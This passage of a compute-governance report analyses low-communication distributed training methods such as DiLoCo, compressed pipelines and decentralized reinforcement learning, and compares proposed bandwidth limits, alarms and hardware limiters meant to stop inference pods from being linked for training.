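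The peers trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent an average of 70 seconds on the exchange, so they were computing 94.5 percent of the time. Lidin and colleagues give this figure for connections of at most 500 Mb/s down and 110 Mb/s up per node. The 70-second exchange is hard to reconcile with those speeds if a node means a whole eight-GPU peer. One compressed update is about 2 GB, which takes 145 seconds to upload at 110 Mb/s, and the updates of 19 other peers take ten minutes to download at 500 Mb/s. The numbers would roughly fit if each GPU had its own connection of that speed. Even with one connection per peer, the exchange would take about 12 minutes, short enough for Streaming DiLoCo to overlap it fully with 20 minutes of computing.

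With SparseLoCo's compression and H = 30, the two pods of 256 H100s would need about 8 megabytes per second to avoid any delay, less than 1 percent of the bureau's limit.

Each of Covenant's peers uploaded one copy of its update to an internet storage service, and all the others downloaded it from there. One upload can therefore lead to 19 downloads, so a cap on outgoing traffic alone would leave most of the exchange unrestricted.

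Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with others on tests including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage. Random guessing would score about 25 percent on either.

| Model | Where it was trained | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 70.3 |
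| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | One cluster | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 41.7 | 76.2 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as two models of similar size trained over fast links, even though one of them, LLaMA-2-70B, saw almost twice as many tokens. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled. They ended training with a short phase on higher-quality data, including instructions, code and mathematics, which may explain some of Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU. The comparison models are also old. *ImportAI 449* describes Covenant-72B as a model users would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024 but a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

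Finishing a training run across slow links doesn't guarantee a good model. Nous Research trained Consilience with DeMo, a method that exchanges heavily compressed updates at every step, and the model scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the run as the largest distributed pre-training run up to then and says that the company's next runs would focus on performance. No matching model was trained in a single cluster for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the low score was due to the slow links and how much to the data or the training recipe.

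### How much quality the slow links cost

Decoupled DiLoCo is a cleaner test because Google trained the same models with and without it. Google divided the accelerators into eight groups that exchanged one of the model's 24 fragments at each step. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way on 1 trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on vision tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. Dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters also matched the results of ordinary training. The method needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

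The groups in Decoupled DiLoCo don't wait for one another. A central program combines the fragments from whichever groups are ready and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. A group that stops for repairs can catch up later. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, the eight groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that could drop failed machines. The groups can also use different generations of chips. These features would suit an owner of fixed sets, whose pods would differ in age and lose chips at different times. The central program runs on ordinary CPUs, so it doesn't have to be part of any pod.

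*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) requires even less coordination. Its groups mix their parameters only approximately, so their copies of the model stay similar but not identical. The results were comparable to DiLoCo's or nearly the same, and failed connections disrupted training less.

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (October 2026) reports a less favorable result from training one small model with DiLoCo on three supercomputers of different types. After 20,000 steps, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, was 34.7, substantially worse than the 28.2 of a model trained in one place. Communication added only 6 percent to the training time when the sites exchanged data every 1,000 steps. The paper calls the value of such training "operational rather than competitive", since it lets researchers combine scattered allotments of computer time.

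These results may differ partly because of scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo* reports that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, and the supercomputer test was small. That test also used machines that were much less alike.

All of these runs had few full copies of the model, while a large cluster of fixed sets would have hundreds. Epoch AI, drawing on a 2025 study of how DiLoCo scales, estimates that going from one copy to eight lowers quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend, it expects training with 10,000 copies to need about six times as much compute as training on a single cluster. By the same rule, the effective compute of 100,000 accelerators would fall by a factor of 3.2 in pods of 256 and 4.1 in racks of 72.

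A 3.2-fold penalty is significant but not prohibitive. In 100 days, 100,000 H100s running at 400 trillion operations per second each perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. With the penalty, that is equivalent to 1.1 × 10²⁶, just past California's threshold and about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The trend is based on experiments with at most 16 copies, so the real penalty could be quite different. Google's results with eight copies show almost no penalty, although test averages are too coarse to reveal a modest loss.

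### Models too large for one pod

DiLoCo requires every pod to hold a full copy of the model being trained. A model as large as Lucid Computing's 60-trillion-parameter example doesn't fit in one pod, so its owner would have to split it across several. The usual way is pipeline parallelism, which puts successive layers in different pods.

Pipeline training can't save traffic by waiting H steps, as DiLoCo does, because the pods must pass intermediate results forward and corrections back for every token. However, wider models spend a smaller share of their time sending data. If a model's layers become twice as wide, each token produces twice as many intermediate results but needs four times as much computing. A 2023 paper on SWARM, a pipeline method for unreliable machines with slow connections, calls this the square-cube law.

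If a 70-billion-parameter model is split evenly between two pods of 256 H100s each, the pair can process about 490,000 tokens per second. Models of this size typically have layers 8,192 numbers wide, so at 2 bytes per number, each token produces about 16 kilobytes at the boundary between the pods. Each pod would then have to send 8 GB/s, and an external limit of 1 GB/s would make training eight times slower.

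Compression can also close that gap. Pluralis Research, a company that works only on decentralized training, developed a method that confines the intermediate results to a small set of patterns. Epoch AI says this shrinks them by up to 100 times, which would reduce the 8 GB/s in the example to 80 megabytes per second. According to slides from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, the method was used to train a model with 8 billion parameters over links of 80 megabits per second without any loss.

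SWARM also gives the same layers to several machines, so if one fails or slows down, the others take over its work. These machines still need to average their gradients, and a developer can use DiLoCo for that too. A large run on fixed sets could combine the two methods by splitting each copy of the model across a chain of pods and having many such chains exchange their accumulated changes.

In July 2026, Pluralis showed that a pipeline can work with hundreds of participants. *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters that 330 machines trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Most were consumer GPUs on internet connections, and they joined and left throughout. For the same computing power, the network processed 63 percent as many tokens as a centralized set of H100s, and the model was only slightly worse than one trained centrally. The participants' GPUs were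 too small to train a full copy of the model, and pods would face the same problem with a much larger model.

Another approach removes most of the traffic between layers. In ordinary training, the error signal for an early layer has to travel back through all the later ones. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) instead divides the model into blocks and gives each one its own task. A block receives the correct answer with random noise added and learns to recover the original answer, and different blocks specialize in different amounts of noise. The blocks don't need one another until the model is finished, so a machine can train one block without holding the rest.

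Their best model had a prediction error of 1.359, close to the roughly 1.32 of an ordinary model. But it had only about a dozen layers, and it learned from Wikipedia text one character code at a time. The result also depended on updates arriving promptly. In a simulated wide-area network, training was as good as with perfect links when 86 percent of updates arrived on time, and clearly worse when only 22 percent did. If the approach worked for large models, slow links would do little to stop anyone from splitting a model across pods, but these experiments were too small to show whether it would.

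### How far Epoch AI expects it to scale

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that bandwidth probably won't stop training over the internet from catching up with the largest centralized runs. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the known techniques for reducing communication, a long interval between exchanges and 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that using 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of the changes would allow a model eight times larger, trained with about 64 times as much compute. Overlapping the exchange with computing would add another factor of four.

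Epoch AI expects a lack of computing power to hold these projects back instead. The compute used in decentralized runs had grown by a factor of 20 per year since 2020, compared with 5 for the largest centralized runs, but was still about 1,000 times smaller. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. To judge whether the growth could last, Epoch AI looked at other volunteer networks. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on people's home computers, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, enough to pay for a data center that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

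The record has grown more slowly since then. Rahman puts Covenant-72B at 4.8 × 10²³ operations, still within the range Epoch AI gave in December for the largest decentralized runs. That is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

This is only partly reassuring for fixed sets. The main obstacle Epoch AI identifies is that volunteers and small companies can't gather enough accelerators. A company or government that has bought a thousand pods already has them, probably in one building, under one management and with reliable power. That owner has only the bandwidth problem left, and Epoch AI is optimistic that developers can solve it.

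### The May 2026 analysis

Many proposals require companies to report large clusters, on the assumption that large models need them. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, asks whether a well-funded developer could instead train a large model on many small clusters. A designer of fixed sets has to answer a similar question.

The analysis deliberately assumes difficult conditions. Each group of chips has no more computing power than 16 H100s, the level at which a proposed international agreement would require registration. The groups communicate at 100 Mb/s with a delay of 100 milliseconds, and the developer has about two years. Rahman built a simulator that starts from the operations the chips perform and multiplies them by an efficiency between 0 and 1. That efficiency is the product of up to four factors:

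- The interval between exchanges costs 2 to 10 percent in the runs that Rahman models. For a 250-billion-parameter model the factor is about 1 − 0.05 × log₁₀(H), or 0.91 at H = 50.
- Compression by a factor of 150 costs about 1 percent, an assumption based on Covenant-72B.
- Averaging many copies is usually the most expensive part. This factor ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15.
- Compressing the intermediate results costs more, but only in runs that use a pipeline.

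The last column of the table also adjusts for model size. A small group of chips can hold only a small model, so a developer with a large computing budget ends up training it on far more data than is efficient. The column shows how much compute a developer with one cluster and a well-chosen model size would need for the same quality.

| Operations, after the efficiency loss | Comparable with | Groups | Cost of hardware | Equivalent in one well-planned run |
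|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Ban in the proposed agreement (10²⁴) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU threshold | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | California threshold | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold and produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The table supports the first claim much better than the second. From the second row to the last, the cost rises by a factor of more than 120, while the equivalent compute roughly triples. The $3.8 billion run has an equivalent compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about what GPT-4 used and less than a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Rahman argues that the adjustment is too harsh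 on models trained with moderately more data than is optimal, since they are cheaper to run after training. But the last run goes far beyond a moderate excess, using 51 times the optimal amount.

The simulator also extrapolates beyond the experiments behind its efficiency factors, which used at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. The largest configurations have up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers it a robust finding that developers can pass the thresholds, but considers the exact values uncertain, especially above 10²⁶ operations. The analysis also assumes that developers have enough good training text, which for the largest runs means tens of trillions of tokens.

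Link speed strongly affects cost only when the link is very slow. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, Rahman's cheapest hardware costs $13 million at 1,000 Mb/s, $31 million at 100 Mb/s, $119 million at 30 Mb/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mb/s. The last increase is partly due to a change of method, because at 10 Mb/s the simulator switches to a pipeline with over 3,000 groups, which also trains a better model. The 100-millisecond delay has almost no effect, because each exchange takes far longer than that.

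Rahman briefly says that fixed sets would directly block the communication DiLoCo depends on. Rahman's own analysis contradicts this for the best-known version of the proposal, which limits external communication to 1 GB/s. That is 8,000 Mb/s, or 80 times the speed of the links in the main scenario. The claim would hold only for a much lower limit.

Fixed sets could also be easier to link than Rahman's small groups because they have more memory. A GB200 rack has about ten times the memory of 16 H100s, and a pod of 256 H100s has 16 times as much. Each could therefore train a larger model, and a given amount of computing power would need fewer copies. Limits on model size and the number of copies are the two largest penalties in Rahman's results. Rahman notes that costs rise much less steeply when the groups are larger, and recommends limiting memory as well as computing power. A limit of 1,280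 GB per unregistered group would raise the cost of a 10²⁵-operation run by about 50 percent.

### Reinforcement learning

The methods described so far all reduce traffic between pods during pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. Some later phases need little traffic even without these methods. Reinforcement learning is mostly inference, because the model has to attempt many tasks before training can reinforce the approaches that worked. Pods can produce those attempts separately.

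Only the pods that update the parameters have to exchange gradients. The others receive a new version of the model from time to time and send back the text they generate. Epoch AI explains that in asynchronous reinforcement learning this text often comes from a version two to five updates old, so the pods can keep working while the next version is being sent.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, from 2025, was the largest decentralized run of this kind when Epoch AI reviewed the field. It used attempts from more than 800 machines to train a model with 32 billion parameters. Producing the attempts took four times as much computing power as training on them, partly because the system discarded groups in which all the attempts were equally good or equally bad, since the model could learn nothing from them.

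Almost all the traffic came from sending out the model. In Prime Intellect's technical report, distributing a new 62 GB version took about 14 minutes on average, or roughly 590 Mb/s. A pod with an external limit of 1 GB/s could load the same file in about a minute. The attempts are only text, so they use no more of the link than answers to customers would. A limit that permits normal inference therefore also permits sending the attempts, and the only large transfer it could slow is the repeated loading of new versions.

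An owner can't link unlimited pods this way, because at INTELLECT-2's ratio, one training pod keeps about four others busy. A bigger run needs several training pods, which must combine their updates using DiLoCo or another method. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized cluster.

### Synthetic data and adapters

Some pods can also generate training data for another pod by running a finished model to produce worked solutions or cleaned-up text. Prime Intellect did the generation step in SYNTHETIC-2, using scattered machines and pipeline parallelism to run models too large for a single machine. Only text has to travel between pods, so a slow link is enough. All 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3 would come to about 59 TB at 4 bytes each, which would cross a 1 GB/s link in less than 17 hours. However, the pod that trains on the text still has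 to do all the computing for that training, so synthetic data can improve a single-pod run but can't make more computing power available to it.

Pods exchange less data when they train only an adapter, which is a small set of parameters added to the model. LoRA, for example, adds two thin grids of numbers beside each large grid in the model. For a large grid of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers and a typical thickness of 16, the two thin grids together contain 2 × 8,192 × 16 numbers, 256 times fewer than the large grid. The 140 GB gradient in the two-pod example would shrink to about half a gigabyte. The pods could exchange it in half a second at every step, while the computing takes 8 seconds, so they wouldn't need DiLoCo. An adapter is too small to hold everything a model learns in pre-training, but it can be enough for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

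How much training could run this way depends on how a developer divides its compute, which few companies publish. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart with about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that it had spent more than 10 percent of the pre-training cost of V3.2 on later phases. Both figures are at least a year old, and they differ too much to give a single share for the frontier. If a developer split its compute evenly, as in xAI's chart, and four-fifths of the reinforcement learning compute went to inference, as in INTELLECT-2, then 40 percent of its training compute could run in separate pods that never exchange gradients.

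## Setting and testing the limit on traffic between pods

The 1 GB/s limit in the Bureau of Industry and Security's example is too high to stop low-communication training. With Covenant-72B's compression, two pods of 256 H100s could train together using less than 1 percent of that bandwidth. A useful limit has to be far below what such training needs, but high enough for a busy inference service.

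Three later proposals set the limit at 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) and 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s). These equal 0.125, 1 and 125 MB/s, so the highest is a thousand times the lowest. All three rely on network equipment or software in the data center, which someone has to inspect or trust. A fixed set would enforce its limit inside the chips, but the same arithmetic applies.

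### Working down from what training needs

Scher and Thiergart based their limit on Llama 3.1 405B and pods of 128 H100s. They estimate that each step of Meta's training run took 6.2 seconds. In ordinary data parallelism, every pod has to send and receive a full gradient in that time. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient is about 812 GB, so each pod needs 131 GB/s in each direction.

Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Meta reported that 16 GPUs could process about 5,000 tokens of users' prompts per second, so a pod of 128 would process about 40,000. Each token can be identified with 17 bits, because the model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so the pod needs 85 KB/s of incoming traffic. Generating text is slower and would need only about 17 KB/s of outgoing traffic.

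Low-communication training removes most of that gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that the pods exchange data every 100 steps instead of every step, as DiLoCo allows, and that compression shrinks each exchange by another factor of 100. They base the compression factor on CocktailSGD, a 2023 method that compressed gradients 117-fold during fine-tuning. Each pod then has to send 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. To make such a run about 100 times slower, they suggest a limit of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s), which is only 1.5 times what inference needs.

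The assumed 10,000-fold reduction still favors the trainer. Covenant-72B achieved a reduction of about 2,200-fold by exchanging data every 30 steps and compressing it 73-fold compared with 16-bit numbers. However, the first DiLoCo experiments worked well with 500 steps between exchanges. A compressed exchange of the Llama model takes 18 hours at 1 Mb/s, so exchanging every 500 steps would lower the slowdown from 105-fold to 21-fold, but the model would be somewhat worse.

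Scher and Thiergart also consider pipeline parallelism. In their example, an owner claims to use 128 pods of 128 H100s for inference but secretly trains a model 128 times deeper than Llama, with one stage in each pod. They give the model unusually narrow layers of 5,000 numbers, which helps the owner because each token then sends only 10 KB of intermediate results across each boundary between pods. A link of 125 KB/s can therefore carry 12.5 tokens per second. With 100-fold compression it could carry 1,250, roughly 2,000 times slower than Llama's training speed of 2.6 million tokens per second.

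That comparison makes the limit look much stronger than it is. A model 128 times deeper needs about 128 times as much computing per token, so the same 16,384 accelerators could process only about 20,000 tokens per second even with fast links. Compared with that speed, the limit slows the pipeline by a factor of 16, or 32 if we include the corrections that most pods have to send back to the previous stage. So if 100-fold compression works for such a large model, a pipeline gets around the 1 Mb/s limit more easily than DiLoCo does with an exchange every 100 steps. Pluralis Research has used this kind of compression on a model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the one in the example.

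### Loading a model through a slow link

At 1 Mb/s, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would solve this with network equipment that has a physical switch. The link would normally run at 1 Mb/s, but the operator could switch it to full speed periodically, for example every 48 hours. Cameras and occasional inspections would confirm the switch's position.

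The owner could use the same fast period to exchange training updates, so the time between periods matters. In 48 hours a pod could complete about 28,000 of Llama's 6.2-second steps, far more than the 500 steps between exchanges that worked well for DiLoCo. If the link ran fast once an hour, the pods would train alone for only about 580 steps at a time, and the limit would do almost nothing to hinder training across pods.

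A safer arrangement would speed up only incoming traffic, so a pod would still have to send its own training updates out through the slow link. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) suggests another safeguard. The operator would first copy the model to a server the inspector trusts, which would check that the file is an approved model and then pass it to the pod at full speed.

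A higher limit mostly removes the delay in loading a model. Lucid Computing's example model of 6 TB would take 69 days to load at 1 MB/s, about 13 hours at 125 MB/s and 100 minutes at 1 GB/s.

### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran the first end-to-end test of the idea on real accelerators, in a project that Scher supervised. They rented two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100s, and connected them with a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. A small program on each server recorded how much data crossed the link and reported it every 15 seconds.

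Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model across both servers produced average traffic of 2 to 3 GB/s. Inference, tested by having Llama 2 70B answer questions, produced about 10 KB/s, at least 200,000 times less. Two alarm thresholds, 1 MB/s and a total of 2 GB in an hour, were then chosen by looking at the graphs.

They also tried to evade the alarms with DiLoCo. The two servers trained Llama 3.1 8B separately for 500 steps at a time and then averaged their changes. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s, which set off the 1 MB/s alarm.

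The owner in this test made little effort to hide the exchange, sending it uncompressed and as fast as the link allowed. At 2 bytes per parameter, an update for an 8-billion-parameter model is 16 GB, but Covenant-72B's compression would shrink it to about 220 MB. An owner could send that every ten minutes at a steady 0.4 MB/s, or 1.3 GB an hour, which is below both thresholds. Ten minutes is a realistic interval, since Covenant's participants exchanged data only about every 21 minutes.

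### Detecting traffic and capping it

The prototype measured traffic and raised alarms, but it never slowed the link. Sarbakysh and Moskvin predict that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would keep the forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time, but they did not run any training under such a limit. The prediction is reasonable for uncompressed DiLoCo, because each 16 GB exchange would take more than four hours. But with Covenant's compression, an exchange would take less than four minutes.

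Unlike an alarm, a hard limit needs no fast measurements and works without anyone watching. An alarm based on measurements every 15 seconds can miss a short burst between two of them, and someone has to respond when it goes off. But a hard limit can interrupt legitimate work, such as a pod loading a model or returning a batch of images, so the operator needs an approved way to do those things.

In the prototype, the inspector's software also runs on the owner's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially easy to fake. It monitors only the main network card and the PCIe connections, not the separate management network. The inference load was light too, at one request every two seconds in the text test for which they give a rate.

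Their own estimate suggests that 1 MB/s, though it suits two A100s, is too low for a large modern pod. They calculate that a pod of 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 could handle up to 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, which comes to 1.4 MB/s for the whole pod at 2 bytes per token. That would exceed even the top of their recommended range for the default limit, 1 to 10 Mb/s (0.125 to 1.25 MB/s).

### Images and video

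Text fits under a limit more easily than other kinds of output. Scher and Thiergart worried that their limit might rule out models that generate images, audio or video, and were unsure how to solve this. Their suggestions include reserving certain pods for such work and inspecting those more closely, or letting models take in images but produce only text.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this concern with two open models, and traffic from both stayed under 1 MB/s. Stable Diffusion XL, which generates 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images, peaked at about 700 KB/s while handling one request every two seconds. A video model that made five-second clips used less, because each clip takes so much computing that the model rarely sends data.

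The whole test system had only four chips. If image traffic rose in proportion to the number of chips, a full-sized pod of 128 would peak at 22 MB/s at least, about 180 times Scher and Thiergart's limit. Newer chips also generate images faster than the A100 does. Stronger image compression would reduce this traffic, but pods that produce images probably need a separate, higher limit.

### Hardware that enforces a limit

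A limiter has to be on every connection that leaves a pod, including those to the next rack. A related device, the network tap, copies traffic for an inspector without interrupting it. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on the connections between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent as much as the data center. Those taps would miss pods that train together inside the building. Cankaya estimates that taps on the much faster internal connections would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent as much as the data center, and would probably have to record a random sample of the traffic.

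A limiter should be simpler than an internal tap, because it only has to count data and hold some of it back. Both sides still have to trust it, though. The inspector may fear that the owner has tampered with it, and the owner may fear that it leaks secrets. Cankaya proposes that the owner attach passive splitters to a tap's output. These divert part of the light in the optical fiber to the owner, who can then see every bit the tap sends to the inspector. The same approach would work for a limiter that reports its readings.

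According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, a 2026 prototype from the company Amodo uses data processing units (network cards with their own programmable processors) to limit the traffic of each tray in a rack. This is closer to a physical cap than software on the owner's server, but it is still separate from the AI chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a different pilot, in which taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s record traffic so that an inspector can later repeat some of the computations. The paper gives no results for the limiter, so the speed the limiter can enforce and its resistance to tampering remain open questions.

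AI companies already have one reason to restrict outgoing traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic uses bandwidth limits to make it harder to steal a model's parameters. Preventing theft requires a stricter limit than discouraging training does. Scher and Thiergart point out that a limit that stretches each gradient exchange to ten hours may be enough to discourage training, but would hardly slow a thief who could copy a whole model in that time.

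An owner might bypass the limiter with a hidden radio. Scher and Thiergart warn that a 500 Mb/s link, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for distributed training. They suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Much slower leaks matter less. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that copying a 70-billion-parameter model at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years. An inspector can therefore tolerate a leak of a few kilobits per second, which is less than 1 percent of even the 1 Mb/s limit.

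### Working up from what inference needs

Lucid Computing bases its limit on the busiest inference service it expects, then calculates how much that limit would slow training. It estimates that a pod of 72 accelerators (one GB200 rack) serving a 6-trillion-parameter model could read 450,000 tokens per second. At 4 bytes per token, that is 1.8 MB/s, which Lucid triples to 5 to 6 MB/s to allow for encryption and formatting. If users send many images, incoming traffic could reach 30 to 60 MB/s. Lucid sets the limit at about double the top of that range, 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute.

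The company claims that its design would make it at least 350 times slower to train a new model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size of the one the pod serves. Lucid sells verification technology and has not yet built or tested this design. It also says that an AI research tool, based on Anthropic's Claude, generated the appendix with the calculation. The steps are simple enough to check by hand:

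1. With no limit on traffic, a rack could process 12,000 tokens per second of the large model, which uses 4 trillion parameters for each token.
2. The model's training state fills 16 racks, even with the CPUs' memory included, so each token crosses 15 boundaries on the way forward and 15 on the way back.
3. Each crossing carries 16,384 numbers of 2 bytes, so one token causes almost 1 MB of traffic in total.
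4. At 125 MB/s per rack, this allows about 127 tokens per second for each rack instead of 12,000, a slowdown of 94.
5. Random routing multiplies the slowdown by 16, to about 1,500.
6. Lucid then assumes that the owner can compress the intermediate results fourfold, which brings it down to about 375.

Random routing is Lucid's main addition to earlier proposals. All data sent to the pods has to pass through a router that picks the destination at random, and the pods can't contact one another directly. A customer's question can go to any pod that has the model. But in a pipeline, the intermediate results are useful only to a pod that holds the next set of layers. If one pod in 16 holds them, the owner needs 16 attempts on average, and every failed attempt uses up part of a pod's limit on incoming traffic.

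The appendix's calculation starts from Nvidia's peak speed with sparsity, which is twice the rack's peak without it, but the arithmetic is otherwise correct. At half that speed, the unrestricted rack processes 6,000 tokens per second, and every slowdown is half as large. The table uses the corrected speed and adds a case with 100-fold compression. Scher and Thiergart assume that figure, and it is the most that Epoch AI attributes to Pluralis's method.

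| Compression of intermediate results | Slowdown from the traffic limit alone | Slowdown with random routing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 755 |
| 4-fold | 12 | 189 |
| 100-fold | None | 8 |

The claimed slowdown of "at least 350" therefore depends on weak compression and on the router. The appendix's summary supports only a slowdown of at least 100, because it allows for somewhat better compression and a model with narrower layers. Lowering the assumed chip speed also lowers the estimated inference traffic, so Lucid could halve its limit and recover the factor of two. The lower limit would still give little protection against 100-fold compression, if anyone can make that work on a model this size.

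Only the middle column would apply to fixed sets. The router is a separate machine, and an inspector has to control which pods are behind it. Lucid warns that if the owner chooses the pods, all those behind one router could hold the same layers, which would make every random choice correct. It recommends that auditors regularly shuffle the pods. An exporter that sells fixed sets to a buyer it distrusts can't count on having the router, the inspector or the shuffling.

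Random routing also makes ordinary inference take more computation. A long conversation normally returns to the same machine, which still has the conversation's intermediate results in memory. With a random router, the new pod has to read the whole conversation again each time. Lucid also requires that pods do nothing except answer requests, so software outside the pod has to run a model's web searches and programs and send the results back as new requests.

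### Models that fit in one pod

Lucid Computing's estimate covers only models larger than those the pods serve. For smaller models, it gives no calculation and says only that the limit and the router would prevent efficient training across several pods. DiLoCo makes that doubtful because every pod in a DiLoCo run needs the same average, so whichever pod the router picks can use what it receives.

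The traffic limit is not much of an obstacle either. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, an update compressed as in Covenant-72B would be about 18 GB, which takes two and a half minutes to send at 125 MB/s. If each rack processes 2 million tokens per step, 100 steps take about five minutes. The exchange would finish while the racks were still computing, so the limit would cause no delay. This assumes that a server outside the pods averages the updates and compresses the result equally well.

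*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes Lucid Computing's plan to test some of these mechanisms, including a traffic limiter and random routing, on two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. The goals include detecting traffic above an approved threshold. A team at the institute will try to defeat the system using a plan that Lucid does not see beforehand, and the results will be published even if they are bad. Lucid says scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators is an unsolved problem. A test with 16 GPUs also will not show how a model larger than a rack behaves under the limit.

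### Why the proposals differ a thousandfold

The table compares the three limits with the bureau's. Its last column applies each limit to a pod of 128 H100s and shows how much it would slow the low-communication Llama run that needs 13.1 MB/s.

| Proposal | Pod | Limit per pod | Limit per chip | Slowdown of the Llama run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 0.125 MB/s | 1 KB/s | 105 |
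| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 1 MB/s | 500 KB/s | 13 |
| Lucid Computing | 72 Blackwell accelerators | 125 MB/s | 1,700 KB/s | None |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 256 accelerators | 1,000 MB/s | 3,900 KB/s | None |

Most of the gap between Scher and Thiergart's limit and Lucid's comes from different estimates of how much data inference needs. In Scher and Thiergart's older calculation, a pod reads 85 KB/s of text. Lucid's rack reads 21 times as much, mainly because the chips are newer and the model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Encryption and formatting triple that, and images multiply it by another 11. Lucid also uses a larger safety margin, about 2x instead of 1.5x.

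The proposals also focus on models of different sizes. Scher and Thiergart want to slow down training in which many pods work together on a model that fits in one. Lucid is mainly concerned with models larger than today's, for which the owner has to use a pipeline, and it calculated no slowdown for smaller ones.

A limit per pod and a limit per chip can have very different effects. If 1 MB/s applies to a whole pod of 128 H100s, the Llama run becomes 13 times slower. If a regulator instead keeps the prototype's 500 KB/s per chip, the same pod is allowed to exchange up to 64 MB/s, and the run doesn't slow down. A rule has to specify the size and type of pod along with the limit.

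### A procedure for setting and revising a limit

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the inspector propose a default limit and that an owner with unusual needs argue for a higher one. They list a better method for choosing the number as future work. The steps below are one way to choose the limit, using a GB200 rack that handles only text as the example.

1. Decide which training run to prevent and how much slower it should be. A slowdown of 100 turns a three-month run into one of 25 years, while a slowdown of 10 turns it into two and a half years, which a determined government might accept.

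2. Measure inference traffic on fully loaded pods, separately for each direction and each type of content. Lucid's estimates for text are 5 to 6 MB/s coming in and 1 to 2 MB/s going out. Doubling them gives limits of 12 and 4 MB/s. The lower, outgoing limit is the main obstacle to training across pods.

3. Calculate the slowdown for every known training method, using the best published compression. With 4 MB/s going out, Lucid's 60-trillion-parameter pipeline would be about 370 times slower with 4-fold compression and 15 times slower with 100-fold compression. A DiLoCo run the size of DeepSeek-V3 would be 15 times slower if the racks exchanged data every 100 steps, but only 3 times slower at every 500. A separate outgoing limit therefore slows a large pipeline more than Lucid's router does, and it requires no extra machine.

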